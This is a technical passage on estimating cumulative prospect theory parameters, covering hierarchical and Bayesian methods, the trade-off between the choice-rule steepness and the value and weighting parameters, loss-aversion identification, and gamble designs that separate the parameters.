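Hierarchical methods give each person separate parameters but use the rest of the group's choices to help determine which values are plausible. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Murphy and ten Brincke, 2018) developed a version for logit prospect theory and tested it on the data that Kovalenko and colleagues later reused.

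The 142 participants came from the subject pool of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. They faced the same 91 pairs of gambles in two sessions about two weeks apart. Every gamble had two outcomes, between a loss of 100 units and a gain of 100. In 35 pairs all outcomes were gains, in 25 all were losses, and in another 25 the gambles mixed gains and losses. The remaining six pairs offered a choice between a certain zero and a gamble with one gain and one loss, which helps to measure loss aversion separately from risk aversion. The order of the pairs and the position of the gambles on the screen were random in the first session and reversed in the second. Participants received a fixed fee plus the outcome of one randomly selected gamble, which gave them a reason to take every choice seriously.

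The estimation has two stages. The first finds how the parameters are distributed in the population. Murphy and ten Brincke assumed a lognormal distribution for each of α, λ, γ and δ, which rules out negative values and allows a long tail of high ones, and estimated its location and scale by maximum likelihood. The second stage fits each person separately, multiplying the likelihood of their choices by the population density of the trial values:

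g(α)·g(λ)·g(γ)·g(δ)·L_i(α, λ, γ, δ, φ).

The weights matter most when several sets of values fit a person's choices about equally well. Suppose an exponent of 0.3 gives a log-likelihood of −45.0, while an exponent of 0.7 gives −45.2. Individual estimation would give 0.3. If values near 0.7 are five times as common in the population, the weight adds ln 5, or 1.6, in favour of 0.7, which outweighs the difference of 0.2. Murphy and ten Brincke describe this as breaking "ties" or near ties. If 0.3 fit the person's choices much better than 0.7, the estimate would stay close to 0.3.

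The method estimated individual risk preferences significantly more reliably than other common methods. It also improved the log-likelihood of the second-session choices under the parameters from the first session. But it did not raise the average percentage of choices predicted correctly.

These two results are compatible, because the percentage correct ignores how far a predicted probability is from one half. A method that replaces a prediction of 95 percent with a more realistic 75 percent improves the log-likelihood without changing the number of correct predictions. There may also be little room to predict more choices correctly. Kovalenko and colleagues calculated how many choices a model would predict correctly if people chose at random with exactly the probabilities it estimated. The average was 75 percent, and their model, an extension of logit prospect theory, achieved 74 percent.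 For more than half of the participants, the chance of predicting over 85 percent of the choices correctly was below 5 percent.

### What happens to φ without a population weight

Kovalenko and colleagues give a formula for the second stage that contains no g(φ), and they report that it reproduced Murphy and ten Brincke's results precisely. The formula pulls a person's curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting towards typical values, but not φ. Given the other four parameters, φ is the value that maximises the likelihood of that person's own choices. An unusually high estimate therefore stays high, and it can grow without limit if the fitted values rank every chosen option above its alternative.

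The weights still help φ indirectly, by making the estimate of α steadier. The unit of φ depends on this exponent, as the jump from 0.35 to 0.10 in the ten-choice example showed, so a steadier α makes φ steadier too. However, the weights do not reduce the random error in φ that would remain if α were known exactly. Murphy and ten Brincke's finding that risk preference parameters are estimated more reliably therefore does not show that φ is too.

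When φ is near zero, every predicted probability is close to one half whatever the person's tastes. The likelihood then barely depends on α, λ, γ or δ, so the population weights determine their estimates. A participant who chooses almost at random will therefore tend to receive a low φ and ordinary-looking tastes that their choices did not reveal.

### Hierarchical Bayesian estimation

The Bayesian version estimates the group distribution and the individual parameters together. The researcher chooses a prior distribution for the centre and spread of each parameter in the group, and a computer then draws thousands of parameter sets in proportion to their posterior probability. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is.

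Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, set out such a model in full. Their version of prospect theory has seven parameters, because the weighting function can differ between gains and losses. At the individual level, the priors were flat, from 0 to 1 for the exponent and the curvature of the weighting functions, and from 0 to 5 for loss aversion, the height of the weighting functions and the steepness. To link individuals to the group, they transformed each parameter to an unbounded scale, on which the group mean had a standard normal prior and the group standard deviation a flat prior from 0 to 10. They drew 40,000 samples after discarding the first 1,000. In this model, unlike Murphy and ten Brincke's, φ has its own group distribution, so the method pulls extreme values of φ towards the centre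 too, an effect called shrinkage.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) had already applied the approach to prospect theory in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*. In a parameter recovery study, they simulated choices from known parameters and checked whether estimation returned them. The hierarchical estimates were somewhat more accurate than those from individual maximum likelihood, and they varied less. Scheibehenne and Pachur point out that the simulated people all had the same parameter values, so the group mean was the true value for each of them and pulling estimates towards it could only help. In a real group, an extreme estimate may be accurate, and pulling it towards the mean would then make it worse.

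Nilsson and colleagues also found that prospect theory can produce loss aversion without the parameter λ when the exponents for losses and gains are allowed to differ. With an exponent of 0.8 for losses and 0.7 for gains, for example, a loss of 100 has a subjective value of 39.8 and a gain of 100 a value of 25.1, so the loss counts almost 1.6 times as much even if λ is 1. Because separate exponents can lead to serious errors in estimates of λ, Scheibehenne and Pachur used a single exponent for both.

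In both studies, hierarchical estimates of the steepness φ were lower than individual ones. A likely reason is that individual fits overfit. They adjust the estimated tastes to match all of a person's choices, including accidental ones, so the choices look more consistent with those tastes than they really were. The hierarchical method raised estimates of loss aversion in one study and lowered them in the other, possibly because the weighting functions differed.

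Scheibehenne and Pachur's predictions give this explanation some support. They used 64 people's choices in one session to predict their choices in a second, with 138 choices in each session. They measured accuracy by the deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood, so lower is better. Giving every option a probability of 0.5 would produce a deviance of 191. The mean deviance was 149 with individual estimates and 141 with hierarchical ones. This improvement is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual choices from 0.58 to 0.60.

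The ordinary average of the same probabilities, however, was practically identical for the two methods. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute this discrepancy between the measures to φ. If a person takes the higher-valued option most of the time, raising φ always increases the average probability of the actual choices, even when it makes the model's predictions overconfident. The deviance penalises overconfidence heavily, since a single choice to which the model gave a probability of 1 percent adds 9.2 points. Comparing estimation methods by average probability therefore tends to favour the one that gives the higher φ, whether or not that φ is realistic.

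### Is a person's φ stable over time?

*Cognitive models of risky choice* (Glöckner and Pachur, 2012) reports the experiment that the 64 people took part in, which tested whether a person's parameters stay stable over time. The two sessions were a week apart and shared 38 pairs of gambles. The other 100 pairs in each session came from the same three sets of problems. Glöckner and Pachur fitted prospect theory to each person's choices in each session by maximum likelihood, and found that all the parameters, including the steepness, were correlated across the two sessions.

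In Scheibehenne and Pachur's reanalysis, the individual estimates of φ for prospect theory had a mean of 0.72 in the first session and 0.70 in the second, with medians of 0.46 and 0.44. So the group as a whole was about equally consistent both times. A few people had very high values, which pulled the means above the medians.

Whether the same people had high values in both sessions depends on the estimation method. The clearest figures come from TAX, a rival to prospect theory that Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted to the same choices with the same logit rule. In TAX, a gamble's value is a weighted average of its outcomes, with some weight shifted towards the worse ones. The correlation between people's steepness in the two sessions was 0.74 with individual estimation, but only 0.29 with hierarchical estimation. For prospect theory, the correlation for φ was also clearly lower with the hierarchical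 method.

The correlation dropped because of shrinkage. The individual TAX estimates of the steepness ranged up to about 4, and several people had high values in both sessions, which raised the correlation. The hierarchical method compressed the estimates into a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, where small errors can easily change how people rank. It also reduced the absolute difference between each person's two estimates, relative to the average. Individual estimation worked better in these data for identifying which participants are more consistent than others, but it had 138 choices per person to work with. When Scheibehenne and Pachur refitted TAX to only 14 of those choices, the hierarchical method predicted the second session about 4 percent better.

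A correlation of 0.74 over one week suggests that the steepness reflects something fairly lasting about how a person answers questions of this kind. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one group of 64 people and a different model of value, and it doesn't cover longer intervals. Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012), in *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*, measured the prospect-theory parameters of 86 people twice, a month apart. The estimates were remarkably stable for the group, but they changed significantly for a third of the individuals. If someone's tastes change, the unit of φ may change too, so two estimates of φ could differ even if the person is just as consistent as before.

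Low correlations do not prove that people have changed either. Wilcox's simulated people had constant parameters, yet estimates from 100 choices predicted their later behaviour poorly. Part of the difficulty is the model itself. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's fit of prospect theory, the group means of φ and the exponent α had a correlation of −0.92 across the posterior samples, so when one was higher, the other was almost always lower. These two parameters were also among those that the hierarchical method affected most. When the researchers fixed each person's steepness in TAX at its earlier estimate, the shrinkage of the exponent became far weaker.

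## Why can different parameter values fit the same choices?

Scheibehenne and Pachur's correlation of −0.92 between φ and α arises because changes in the two parameters can largely cancel in the formula. Raising the exponent α increases the value of every amount above one unit of money, which widens most value differences, while lowering φ makes choices respond less to those differences. Several other pairs of parameters in logit prospect theory can compensate for each other similarly.

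Some of these trade-offs are exact, meaning that two sets of parameter values imply the same probability for every choice a researcher could offer. The choices then do not identify the parameters, and even unlimited data would not be enough to tell the two sets apart. Other trade-offs are approximate. The probabilities differ, but by so little that a few hundred choices are not enough to distinguish the sets. Statisticians call this problem weak identification, and more data or better-chosen gambles can reduce it.

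### A trade-off that no amount of data can resolve

The exact trade-off is between φ and the scale of value. Choices cannot reveal this scale, so researchers fix it by convention. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) point out in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* that researchers can identify many cognitive models only up to a constraint on the scale.

With the usual value function, x^α, the scale of values depends on the unit of money, so changing pounds to pence turns a φ of 0.30 into about 0.010. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* instead divides each outcome by the largest one before applying the exponent, so the largest outcome has a value of 1. Both conventions fit any set of choices equally well.

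Researchers can also fix the noise and let the size of the values vary. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows that if people differ in how noisy their choices are, setting the noise to 1 for everyone gives more consistent people proportionally larger coefficients on every attribute, as if they cared more about all of them. Doubling all the values gives the same choice probabilities as halving the noise.

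Simulations without noise can help distinguish an unidentified parameter from an imprecisely estimated one. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* used them for a task in which people chose between pairs of items. Removing the noise improved the estimates of the items' average value, but the estimates of how much the values varied between items remained only modestly accurate, so the model probably had more parameters than the choices could determine.

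### What choices at similar stakes reveal

The trade-off between φ and α is approximate, and its strength depends on the stakes. Multiplying every amount in an experiment by k multiplies every outcome value, and therefore every value difference, by k^α, because (kx)^α = k^α·x^α.

It is therefore possible to take a typical stake x out of the formula and write all the outcomes as fractions of it:

log-odds = φ·x^α·d,

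where d is the value difference calculated from the fractions. For an even chance of 50 against a sure 15, the stake is 50 and the fractions are 1 and 0.3, so d = w(0.5) − 0.3^α.

The stake-adjusted steepness, φ·x^α, is the log-odds of choosing a sure x over nothing. It has no units, so it is the same in pounds and in pence. If all the stakes in an experiment are close to x, the choices mainly determine this product, so the many pairs of φ and α that give the same product fit the choices about equally well.

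For example, a stake of 50 has a value of 17.4 with α = 0.73 and of 7.1 with α = 0.50. Combining the higher exponent with φ = 0.30 and the lower one with φ = 0.74 gives a stake-adjusted steepness of 5.2 both times. The agreement holds only near that stake:

| Stake | φ·x^α with α = 0.73, φ = 0.30 | φ·x^α with α = 0.50, φ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 28 | 17 |

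To keep the product of φ and the stake's value constant, φ has to fall by 32 percent for every increase of 0.1 in α at stakes of 50, and by half at stakes of 1,000. This would produce a strong negative correlation between the two estimates even if consistency and attitudes to risk were unrelated in the population. The correlation also depends on the unit of money. If the researcher counted money in units of 50, a stake of 50 would have a value of 1 whatever α was, and this source of the correlation would disappear.

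### How the weighting function can hide a change in α

The exponent stretches values and also appears in d, so it changes the sure amount at which a person is indifferent. With the weighting function from the earlier examples, an even chance of 50 is worth a sure 19.3 when α = 0.73 and a sure 12.5 when α = 0.50. Offering a sure 15 would therefore help to separate the two exponents. With the values of φ above, the model predicts that a person gambles 61 percent of the time with the higher exponent and 44 percent with the lower one.

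However, the weighting function can move the break-even amount back. Take a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its value is w(p)·x^α, so the sure amount worth as much is x·w(p)^(1/α). Inserting Prelec's weighting function turns this into

x·exp(−(δ/α)·(−ln p)^γ).

The exponent α and the height parameter δ affect break-even amounts only through their ratio, δ/α. Lowering α from 0.73 to 0.50 and δ from 0.88 to 0.60 keeps that ratio at about 1.2, so the break-even amounts stay practically the same for every prize and probability. Without a choice rule, α and δ therefore cannot be separated using these simple gambles. Someone with a strongly curved value function and larger decision weights will rank the gambles in the same order as someone with a straighter value function and smaller weights, if the ratio is the same for both.

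In principle, the logit rule can distinguish between parameter values that otherwise fit the same choices, because it also uses the size of the value difference and how that size grows with the stakes. The table below shows how much this helps, with γ = 0.65 in both columns.

| Choice | Probability of gambling with α = 0.73, δ = 0.88, φ = 0.30 | Probability of gambling with α = 0.50, δ = 0.60, φ = 0.74 |
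|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 5, or a sure 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Even chance of 5, or a sure 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Even chance of 50, or a sure 15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Even chance of 50, or a sure 30 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Even chance of 500, or a sure 150 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Even chance of 500, or a sure 300 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At stakes of 50, the larger gap is 4 percentage points. A person would have to answer that question about 500 times before the gap exceeded two standard errors. At stakes of 5, the stake-adjusted steepness differs more, but both sets of parameters give probabilities so close to 50% that they hardly differ. The predictions differ clearly only at stakes of 500.

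Much more extreme parameter values can also produce similar predictions. With α = 0.01, δ = 0.012 and φ = 185, the model predicts probabilities of 0.62 and 0.30 for the two choices at stakes of 50, almost the same as with φ = 0.30. An exponent this close to zero gives every prize a value only slightly above 1, so the values differ very little and φ must be very large to produce a noticeable preference. A very high estimate of φ therefore does not necessarily mean that a person chooses very consistently.

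The stake-adjusted steepness does not correct for this, because it is 192 when φ is 185 and only 5.2 when φ is 0.30. It measures how strongly choices respond to value, and with α = 0.01 a large change in money is a very small change in value. Differentiating the log-odds with respect to the logarithm of the sure amount s gives the response to money itself, which is α·φ·s^α apart from the sign. At the break-even amount, this is 1.9 for both φ = 0.30 and φ = 185, and 1.6 for φ = 0.74. The stake-adjusted steepness is therefore most useful for comparing estimates with similar exponents and weighting functions.

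### Why equal values of φ can mean different things

A raw φ can be misleading because studies can report the same φ with very different values of α. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, fitted a logit version of the original 1979 prospect theory to the choices of 86 people in 20 gambling problems. Their median estimates included φ = 0.41 and α = 0.34. In the experiment by Kovalenko and colleagues, the group that mostly chose with the majority also had a φ of 0.41, but an α of 0.72.

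At stakes of 50, the stake-adjusted steepness is 1.6 when the exponent α is 0.34 and 6.9 when it is 0.72. For a choice between a sure 50 and nothing, the model predicts that a person picks nothing about 18 percent of the time with the lower exponent and about 0.1 percent of the time with the higher one. The same φ can therefore correspond to rather erratic or almost perfectly consistent choices, depending on α.

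This comparison concerns what the parameters mean and does not show that the people in the verbal-report study were less consistent. Sixteen of their 20 problems came from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article, and some prizes were in the thousands of euros. One problem, for example, offered a choice between a 0.1 percent chance of €6,000 and a 0.2 percent chance of €3,000. At stakes of 3,000, φ = 0.41 and α = 0.34 give a stake-adjusted steepness of 6.2, close to the 6.9 that Kovalenko and colleagues' estimates give at stakes of 50. Expressing the same prizes in thousands of euros would raise φ from 0.41 to 4.3.

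The uncertainty in φ and α is also hard to judge from separate intervals. Fuławka and colleagues report 95 percent intervals of 0.14 to 0.74 for φ and 0.23 to 0.53 for α. At stakes of 3,000, combining the two lower ends gives a stake-adjusted steepness of 0.9, and combining the two upper ends gives 52. But if a high φ goes with a low α, as in Scheibehenne and Pachur's fit, those combinations are implausible. Pairing opposite ends gives 4.7 and 9.7, a much narrower range. Readers can see the plausible range directly if a study publishes the joint distribution of the two parameters or an interval for the stake-adjusted steepness.

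Raw values of φ can be misleading even within one experiment. Kovalenko and colleagues estimated a φ of 0.08 for the people who chose with the majority less often. That is about a fifth of the other group's φ, but this group's exponent was higher, at 0.86. At stakes of 50, this group's stake-adjusted steepness is 2.3, a third of the other group's 6.9.

Two analyses of the same choices can also produce very different values of φ. Scheibehenne and Pachur's individual fits to data from Glöckner and Pachur's experiment gave a median of about 0.45, while Broomell, Sloman and He (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies*, give a median of 0.08. Their version of the model has one weighting parameter for both gains and losses, whereas Scheibehenne and Pachur allowed separate weighting functions with adjustable height. The medians differ because φ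 multiplies values that the two models construct differently, not because the participants were more consistent in one analysis.

### What λ measures besides loss aversion

The loss-aversion parameter λ also trades off against φ. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) fitted prospect theory to the choices of ten language models. They point out that λ measures loss aversion only in mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss. Choices between gains do not involve λ. In choices between losses, λ multiplies the values of both options, so raising it has the same effect as raising φ.

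Choices between losses can reveal the product of φ and λ but neither one separately, because the logit rule uses the size of the difference in value, and both parameters multiply that difference. *Diminished Value Discrimination in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes λ as cancelling out when all outcomes are losses, which is true only of the ranking, since multiplying two negative values by the same positive number does not change which is higher. Take an even chance of losing 100 against a sure loss of 30, with the same weighting function for losses as for gains. With φ = 0.30 and λ = 1, a person takes the gamble 32 percent of the time. Doubling either λ or φ alone lowers this to 19 percent.

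Adding choices between gains does not fully solve the problem. These choices determine φ, and if the model assumes the same φ for losses, any difference in consistency between gains and losses changes the estimate of λ. Someone who is not loss averse, but whose choices between losses follow value twice as closely as their choices between gains, would appear to have a λ of 2 in these data. Mixed gambles pull the estimate towards the person's actual loss aversion, but not all the way. Marks and Vollberg warn that λ in their fits to all choices partly reflects how consistently the models chose between losses.

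Separate exponents for gains and losses create a further trade-off. A loss of x then counts more than an equal gain by the factor

λ·x^(α_loss − α_gain).

With exponents of 0.8 for losses and 0.7 for gains, and λ = 1, the model weights a loss 1.17 times as much as an equal gain at stakes of 5, and 1.48 times as much at stakes of 50. If all stakes in an experiment are near 50, a model with equal exponents and λ = 1.48 would describe the balance between gains and losses about as well.

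In the formula, λ alone is the factor at a stake of one unit of money, which few experiments use. If the exponents differ, λ therefore depends on the currency unit. In this example, changing pounds to pence reduces λ from 1 to 0.63, although a loss of £100 still counts 1.58 times as much as an equal gain. A reader who saw only the estimate of 0.63 might conclude that gains mattered more to this person than losses.

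These trade-offs also appear in estimation. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* reports that Nilsson and colleagues, in a parameter recovery study, found that λ was hard to estimate reliably and was correlated with the loss exponent. The paper attributes the correlation to the fact that both parameters describe how people treat losses.

### What simulations show about the size of the problem

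The difficulty also arises outside prospect theory. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argued that it is especially likely in any model that feeds a subjective value function into a probabilistic choice rule. They found high correlations between the parameters of these two components in cumulative prospect theory, in a model of how people sort objects into categories, and in a model of how people recall lists.

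In simulations by Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, the correlations made estimates less accurate. They especially reduced a researcher's chances of detecting a difference between groups, or a link between a parameter and something measured outside the model. Many studies fit prospect theory for these purposes, for example to test whether one group of people is more risk averse than another. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the model represents error, so part of the problem comes from the logit rule.

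Broomell and colleagues replicated the distortion in a simpler model, with a power value function, a logit rule and no probability weighting. They simulated choices with a true α of 0.30. When φ was 1.0, the estimates averaged 0.30. When φ was 0.2, which makes choices noisier, they averaged 0.59. The noisier simulated people appeared much less risk averse, even though their attitude to money was the same.

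Broomell and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the model, in which the logit rule acts on values that α has already transformed. Part of the upward bias probably arises because noisy choices leave α poorly determined, and if the search allows only positive values, estimates can stray further above 0.30 than below it. Whatever the mechanism, comparing α between two groups is unsafe if they may differ in φ. For example, older and younger participants could have identical value functions but yield different estimates of α because one group answered less carefully.

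The size of the distortion varied with the parameter values and the payoffs, so no single correction would work in every case. To map the distortion, Broomell and colleagues developed a faster way to calculate a sampling distribution, which is the spread of estimates that would result from repeating an experiment with the same person many times. The standard approximation, like the standard error for the ten choices, uses only the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, so it always produces an ellipse. In logit prospect theory, the parameter combinations that fit well can lie along a curved ridge, which an ellipse describes badly. The new method compares the choice probabilities under the true parameters with those under every other candidate set, and converts the size of the difference into the chance that estimation would return that candidate set.

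Broomell and colleagues applied the method to Glöckner and Pachur's experiment, in which each person made 138 choices. The median estimates were α = 0.71, γ = 0.72, λ = 1.35 and φ = 0.08. They asked whether a model without probability weighting or loss aversion (γ = 1 and λ = 1) could have produced these estimates if α and φ were free to compensate. The best such model had α = 0.75 and φ = 0.06. A joint test rejected it (p = 0.013), so the trade-offs between parameters did not make γ and λ unnecessary.

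However, the test had low power. If a person's true parameters equaled the median estimates, the experiment would distinguish them from the simpler model only 46 percent of the time. When Broomell and colleagues randomly drew new sets of 138 problems from the original ones, with replacement, the power ranged from 29 to 61 percent. Two laboratories could therefore test the same person with the same kind of gambles and the same number of choices, and reach different conclusions about whether that person weights probabilities or dislikes losses.

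Fixing φ does not remove these problems. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* (Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma, 2020) held both φ and γ at 0.5 and estimated only α, so no other parameter could compensate for it. The study simulated 300 people, each making 200 choices, with a true α of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The estimates clustered tightly around the true value when it was 0.8 but were much more scattered when it was 0.2.

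The stake-adjusted steepness explains why. With φ = 0.5 and a prize of $10, it is 3.2 when α is 0.8 but only 0.8 when α is 0.2, so the simulated people with the low exponent chose much more randomly, although their φ was the same. According to Sloman and colleagues, the scatter arises because a small change in α hardly changes the choice probabilities when α is low, so the choices contain little information about it.

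Similarly, when Sloman and colleagues estimated the probability-weighting parameter γ together with α, the estimates of γ were more precise for simulated people with a high α. A researcher might therefore detect distorted probability weighting in people with nearly linear value functions but miss equally strong distortion in more risk-averse people.

### When choices are random or perfectly consistent

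The trade-offs become extreme at both ends of the range of φ. At φ = 0, the likelihood does not depend on α, λ, γ or δ, so no choice data could identify them.

When φ is just above zero, the other parameters have very little effect on choices. With φ = 0.02, a person with α = 0.73 takes an even chance of 100 over a sure 30 about 51.2 percent of the time. With α = 0.50 and the same weighting function, the sure 30 is the better option, but the person still gambles 49.8 percent of the time. Detecting that difference would take more than 5,000 repetitions of the choice. A search program will still return an estimate of α for such a person, and you can't tell from the estimate alone that it is close to meaningless.

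Perfectly consistent choices create the opposite problem. Suppose someone chooses the even chance of 100 over a sure 30 ten times out of ten. With the value difference held at 2.44, the likelihood of these choices is 0.43 for φ = 1, 0.93 for φ = 2 and 0.99995 for φ = 5. It keeps rising towards 1 as φ increases, so no finite φ maximises it. The estimation program stops when further improvement becomes negligible or when φ reaches an upper limit set by the researcher, so the reported estimate depends on the search settings.

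The other parameters are then known only within limits. Suppose the same person always gambles when the sure amount is 35 or less and never when it is 40 or more. Any parameters that put the break-even amount between 35 and 40 fit these choices perfectly once φ is large enough. With γ = 0.65 and δ = 0.88, any α between about 0.66 and 0.76 does so. If δ is also free, it can compensate for almost any α. A little inconsistency would have helped, because the way a person's choices change around the break-even amount helps to locate it.

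Marks and Vollberg ran into this problem in their second study, which presented gambles as stock trades. A language model could either decline or buy a stock before a news event that was equally likely to raise its price by one percentage or lower it by another. In most conditions, the models chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99 percent of the time, and declined when the expected values were equal.

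If a model always buys when the gain exceeds the loss and never when they are equal, its choices put only loose bounds on λ. When value is proportional to the percentage change, λ can be anything above 1 and below the smallest ratio of gain to loss that the model accepted. The smallest ratio above 1 possible with Marks and Vollberg's grid of amounts is 10 to 9, so even a model that faced this gamble and accepted it could have any λ between 1 and 1.11. A lower exponent for both gains and losses would narrow this range further without changing any choices.

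Marks and Vollberg therefore decided, before interpreting the estimates, that if a fitted model predicted at least 98 percent of the choices correctly, they would report λ in parentheses and draw no conclusions from it. Only one of the six combinations of language model and presentation format in the stock-trading study fell below 98 percent, with a λ of 1.007 (95 percent interval 1.002 to 1.029).

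## Which experiments and constraints separate the parameters?

Researchers can reduce these ambiguities by offering gambles for which the competing parameter values predict different choices, which gives them more information about the person. They can also impose constraints that exclude some of the values, but each constraint is an assumption, and if it is wrong, the estimates of the remaining parameters shift to compensate.

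Two parameter sets from the earlier examples make a useful test case because they predict nearly the same choices between simple gambles at stakes of 50. The high-exponent set has α = 0.73, δ = 0.88 and φ = 0.30. The low-exponent set has α = 0.50, δ = 0.60 and φ = 0.74. Both have γ = 0.65.

### Varying the stakes to separate φ from α

If a researcher multiplies every amount in a pair of gambles by 10, the log-odds grow by a factor of 10^α. Neither φ nor the weighting function affects this factor, so α follows from how quickly choices become more one-sided as the stakes rise. For two stakes x₁ and x₂,

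α = ln(log-odds at x₂ / log-odds at x₁) / ln(x₂ / x₁).

Suppose a person takes an even chance of 50 over a sure 15 in 60.9 percent of cases, and an even chance of 500 over a sure 150 in 91.5 percent. The log-odds are 0.44 and 2.37, which differ by a factor of 5.4. Since the stakes differ by a factor of 10, this factor equals 10^α, so α is 0.73. If α were 0.50, the factor would be only 3.2. Once α and the weighting function are known, the log-odds at either stake determine φ.

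The choices have to be informative at both ends of the range of stakes. At stakes of 5, the person would choose almost at random in the same comparison, and at stakes of 5,000 they would almost always gamble. Researchers can compensate by offering sure amounts well away from the break-even point when stakes are low and close to it when stakes are high. The method also assumes that one exponent and one φ hold over the whole range, and it is expensive if participants play the large gambles for real money.

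### Separating probability weighting from curvature

Varying the probability of a fixed prize traces the shape of the weighting function. But when gambles pay either a prize or nothing, the break-even amounts depend on δ and α only through the ratio δ/α. To separate δ from α, a design also needs gambles whose lower outcome is above zero.

*The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* uses both kinds and elicits certainty equivalents rather than choices. The researchers estimate α and the weight of a 25 percent chance from seven lotteries that each give a 25 percent chance of the higher prize. In four of these, the higher prize is 4, 8, 12 or 16 and the lower prize is zero. In the other three, the higher prize is 16 and the lower prize is 4, 8 or 12. The researchers estimate the rest of the weighting function from another nine lotteries, which pay 16 with probabilities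 from 2.5 to 97.5 percent and otherwise nothing.

The three lotteries with a positive lower outcome are essential for separating the parameters. In the model, a 25 percent chance of a prize is worth the same fraction of that prize whether it is 4 or 16, so the four lotteries that can pay nothing measure only this fraction. The fraction is almost identical under the two test parameter sets, and a 25 percent chance of 16 is worth 3.6 under both. But if the lower outcome is 4 instead of nothing, the lottery is worth 7.5 under the high-exponent set and 8.7 under the low-exponent set.

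A choice experiment separates the parameters best when it combines a positive lower outcome with high stakes. The last column of the table below shows roughly how many times a person would have to answer the question before the two predictions differed by more than two standard errors.

| Choice | Probability of gambling, high-exponent set | Probability of gambling, low-exponent set | Repetitions needed |
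|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 50 or nothing, against a sure 30 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 500 |
| 25 percent chance of 80, otherwise 20, against a sure 40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 105 |
| Even chance of 500 or nothing, against a sure 150 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 27 |
| 25 percent chance of 800, otherwise 200, against a sure 400 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 6 |

In the last choice, the two sets disagree about which option is better, and the stakes are high enough for the disagreement to show.

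Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, reached a similar conclusion about certainty equivalents. The curvature of the value function hardly affects the predicted answers when payoffs vary little, and the weighting function hardly affects them when probabilities vary little.

*Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* uses only probabilities between 20 and 80 percent, where the weighting function is roughly linear, and so leaves weighting out of its logit model. But the weights from a roughly linear function can still differ from the probabilities. With the high-exponent set, a 20 percent chance has a weight of 0.30 and an 80 percent chance a weight of 0.72, so the weights rise only about 70 percent as fast as the probabilities. If the model omits weighting, this difference affects its estimates of the exponent and steepness.

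### What mixed gambles reveal about λ

Mixed gambles are necessary for estimating λ, but they are not enough. In the accept-reject task, a person decides whether to play a series of gambles, each with an even chance of a gain or a loss. If the decision weights for gains and losses are equal, the person is indifferent when gain^α = λ·loss^α, or

gain / loss = λ^(1/α).

Someone who needs a gain twice as large as the loss to accept a gamble has a λ of 2 if α is 1, but 1.66 if α is 0.73. Determining λ therefore requires first estimating α from choices between gains.

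Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, found that estimates of λ are poor even with α fixed at 1. They simulated people who accepted or rejected 100 gambles, with gains and losses from $2 to $20, and fitted the same model that had produced the choices. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30 percent of cases and above 2.62 in another 30 percent.

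Their model includes a bias term, a general tendency to accept or reject gambles whatever the amounts. If gambles are plotted with gains on the horizontal axis and losses on the vertical axis, the ones a person accepts lie on one side of a line. The line's slope is 1/λ, and its height depends partly on the bias. The line can tilt around its middle without changing many of the predicted choices, so a change in the bias can compensate for a change in λ. But the share of gambles a person accepts hardly changes when the line tilts this way, and the simulations recovered it almost perfectly.

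Walasek and Stewart also simulated larger experiments, using 64 gambles with amounts from $6 to $20 and a true λ of 1.26. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 when each person saw the gambles once, 0.15 when they saw them twice and 0.07 when they saw them ten times. The spread is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, as with ordinary sampling error, so these experiments identify λ but estimate it imprecisely. Ten repetitions may be precise enough for some purposes, but they require 640 choices, and most of the studies in Walasek and Stewart's review collected between 64 and 256.

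The choice of amounts contributes to the problem. With this simulation's parameters, the model predicts the answer with more than 98 percent certainty for 41 of the 64 gambles, so only the other 23 are informative. Including very small amounts would help, because the log-odds of accepting approach the bias as the gain and the loss approach zero.

### Near-indifferent pairs, clear-cut pairs and repeats

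The standard error formula for φ shows which pairs are most useful for measuring the steepness. If the values are known, each choice contributes D²·p·(1 − p) to the precision of φ. At exact indifference, D is zero and the choice contributes nothing, because a person would choose each option half the time whatever their φ. When one option is far better, p(1 − p) is so close to zero that the contribution is negligible. The contribution is largest when the log-odds are 2.4, which means the person takes the better option about 92 percent of the time.

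With the high-exponent set, about 82 choices between an even chance of 100 and a sure 13 or 71 would reduce the standard error of φ to 0.05. If the sure amount were 30, it would take more than 300 choices.

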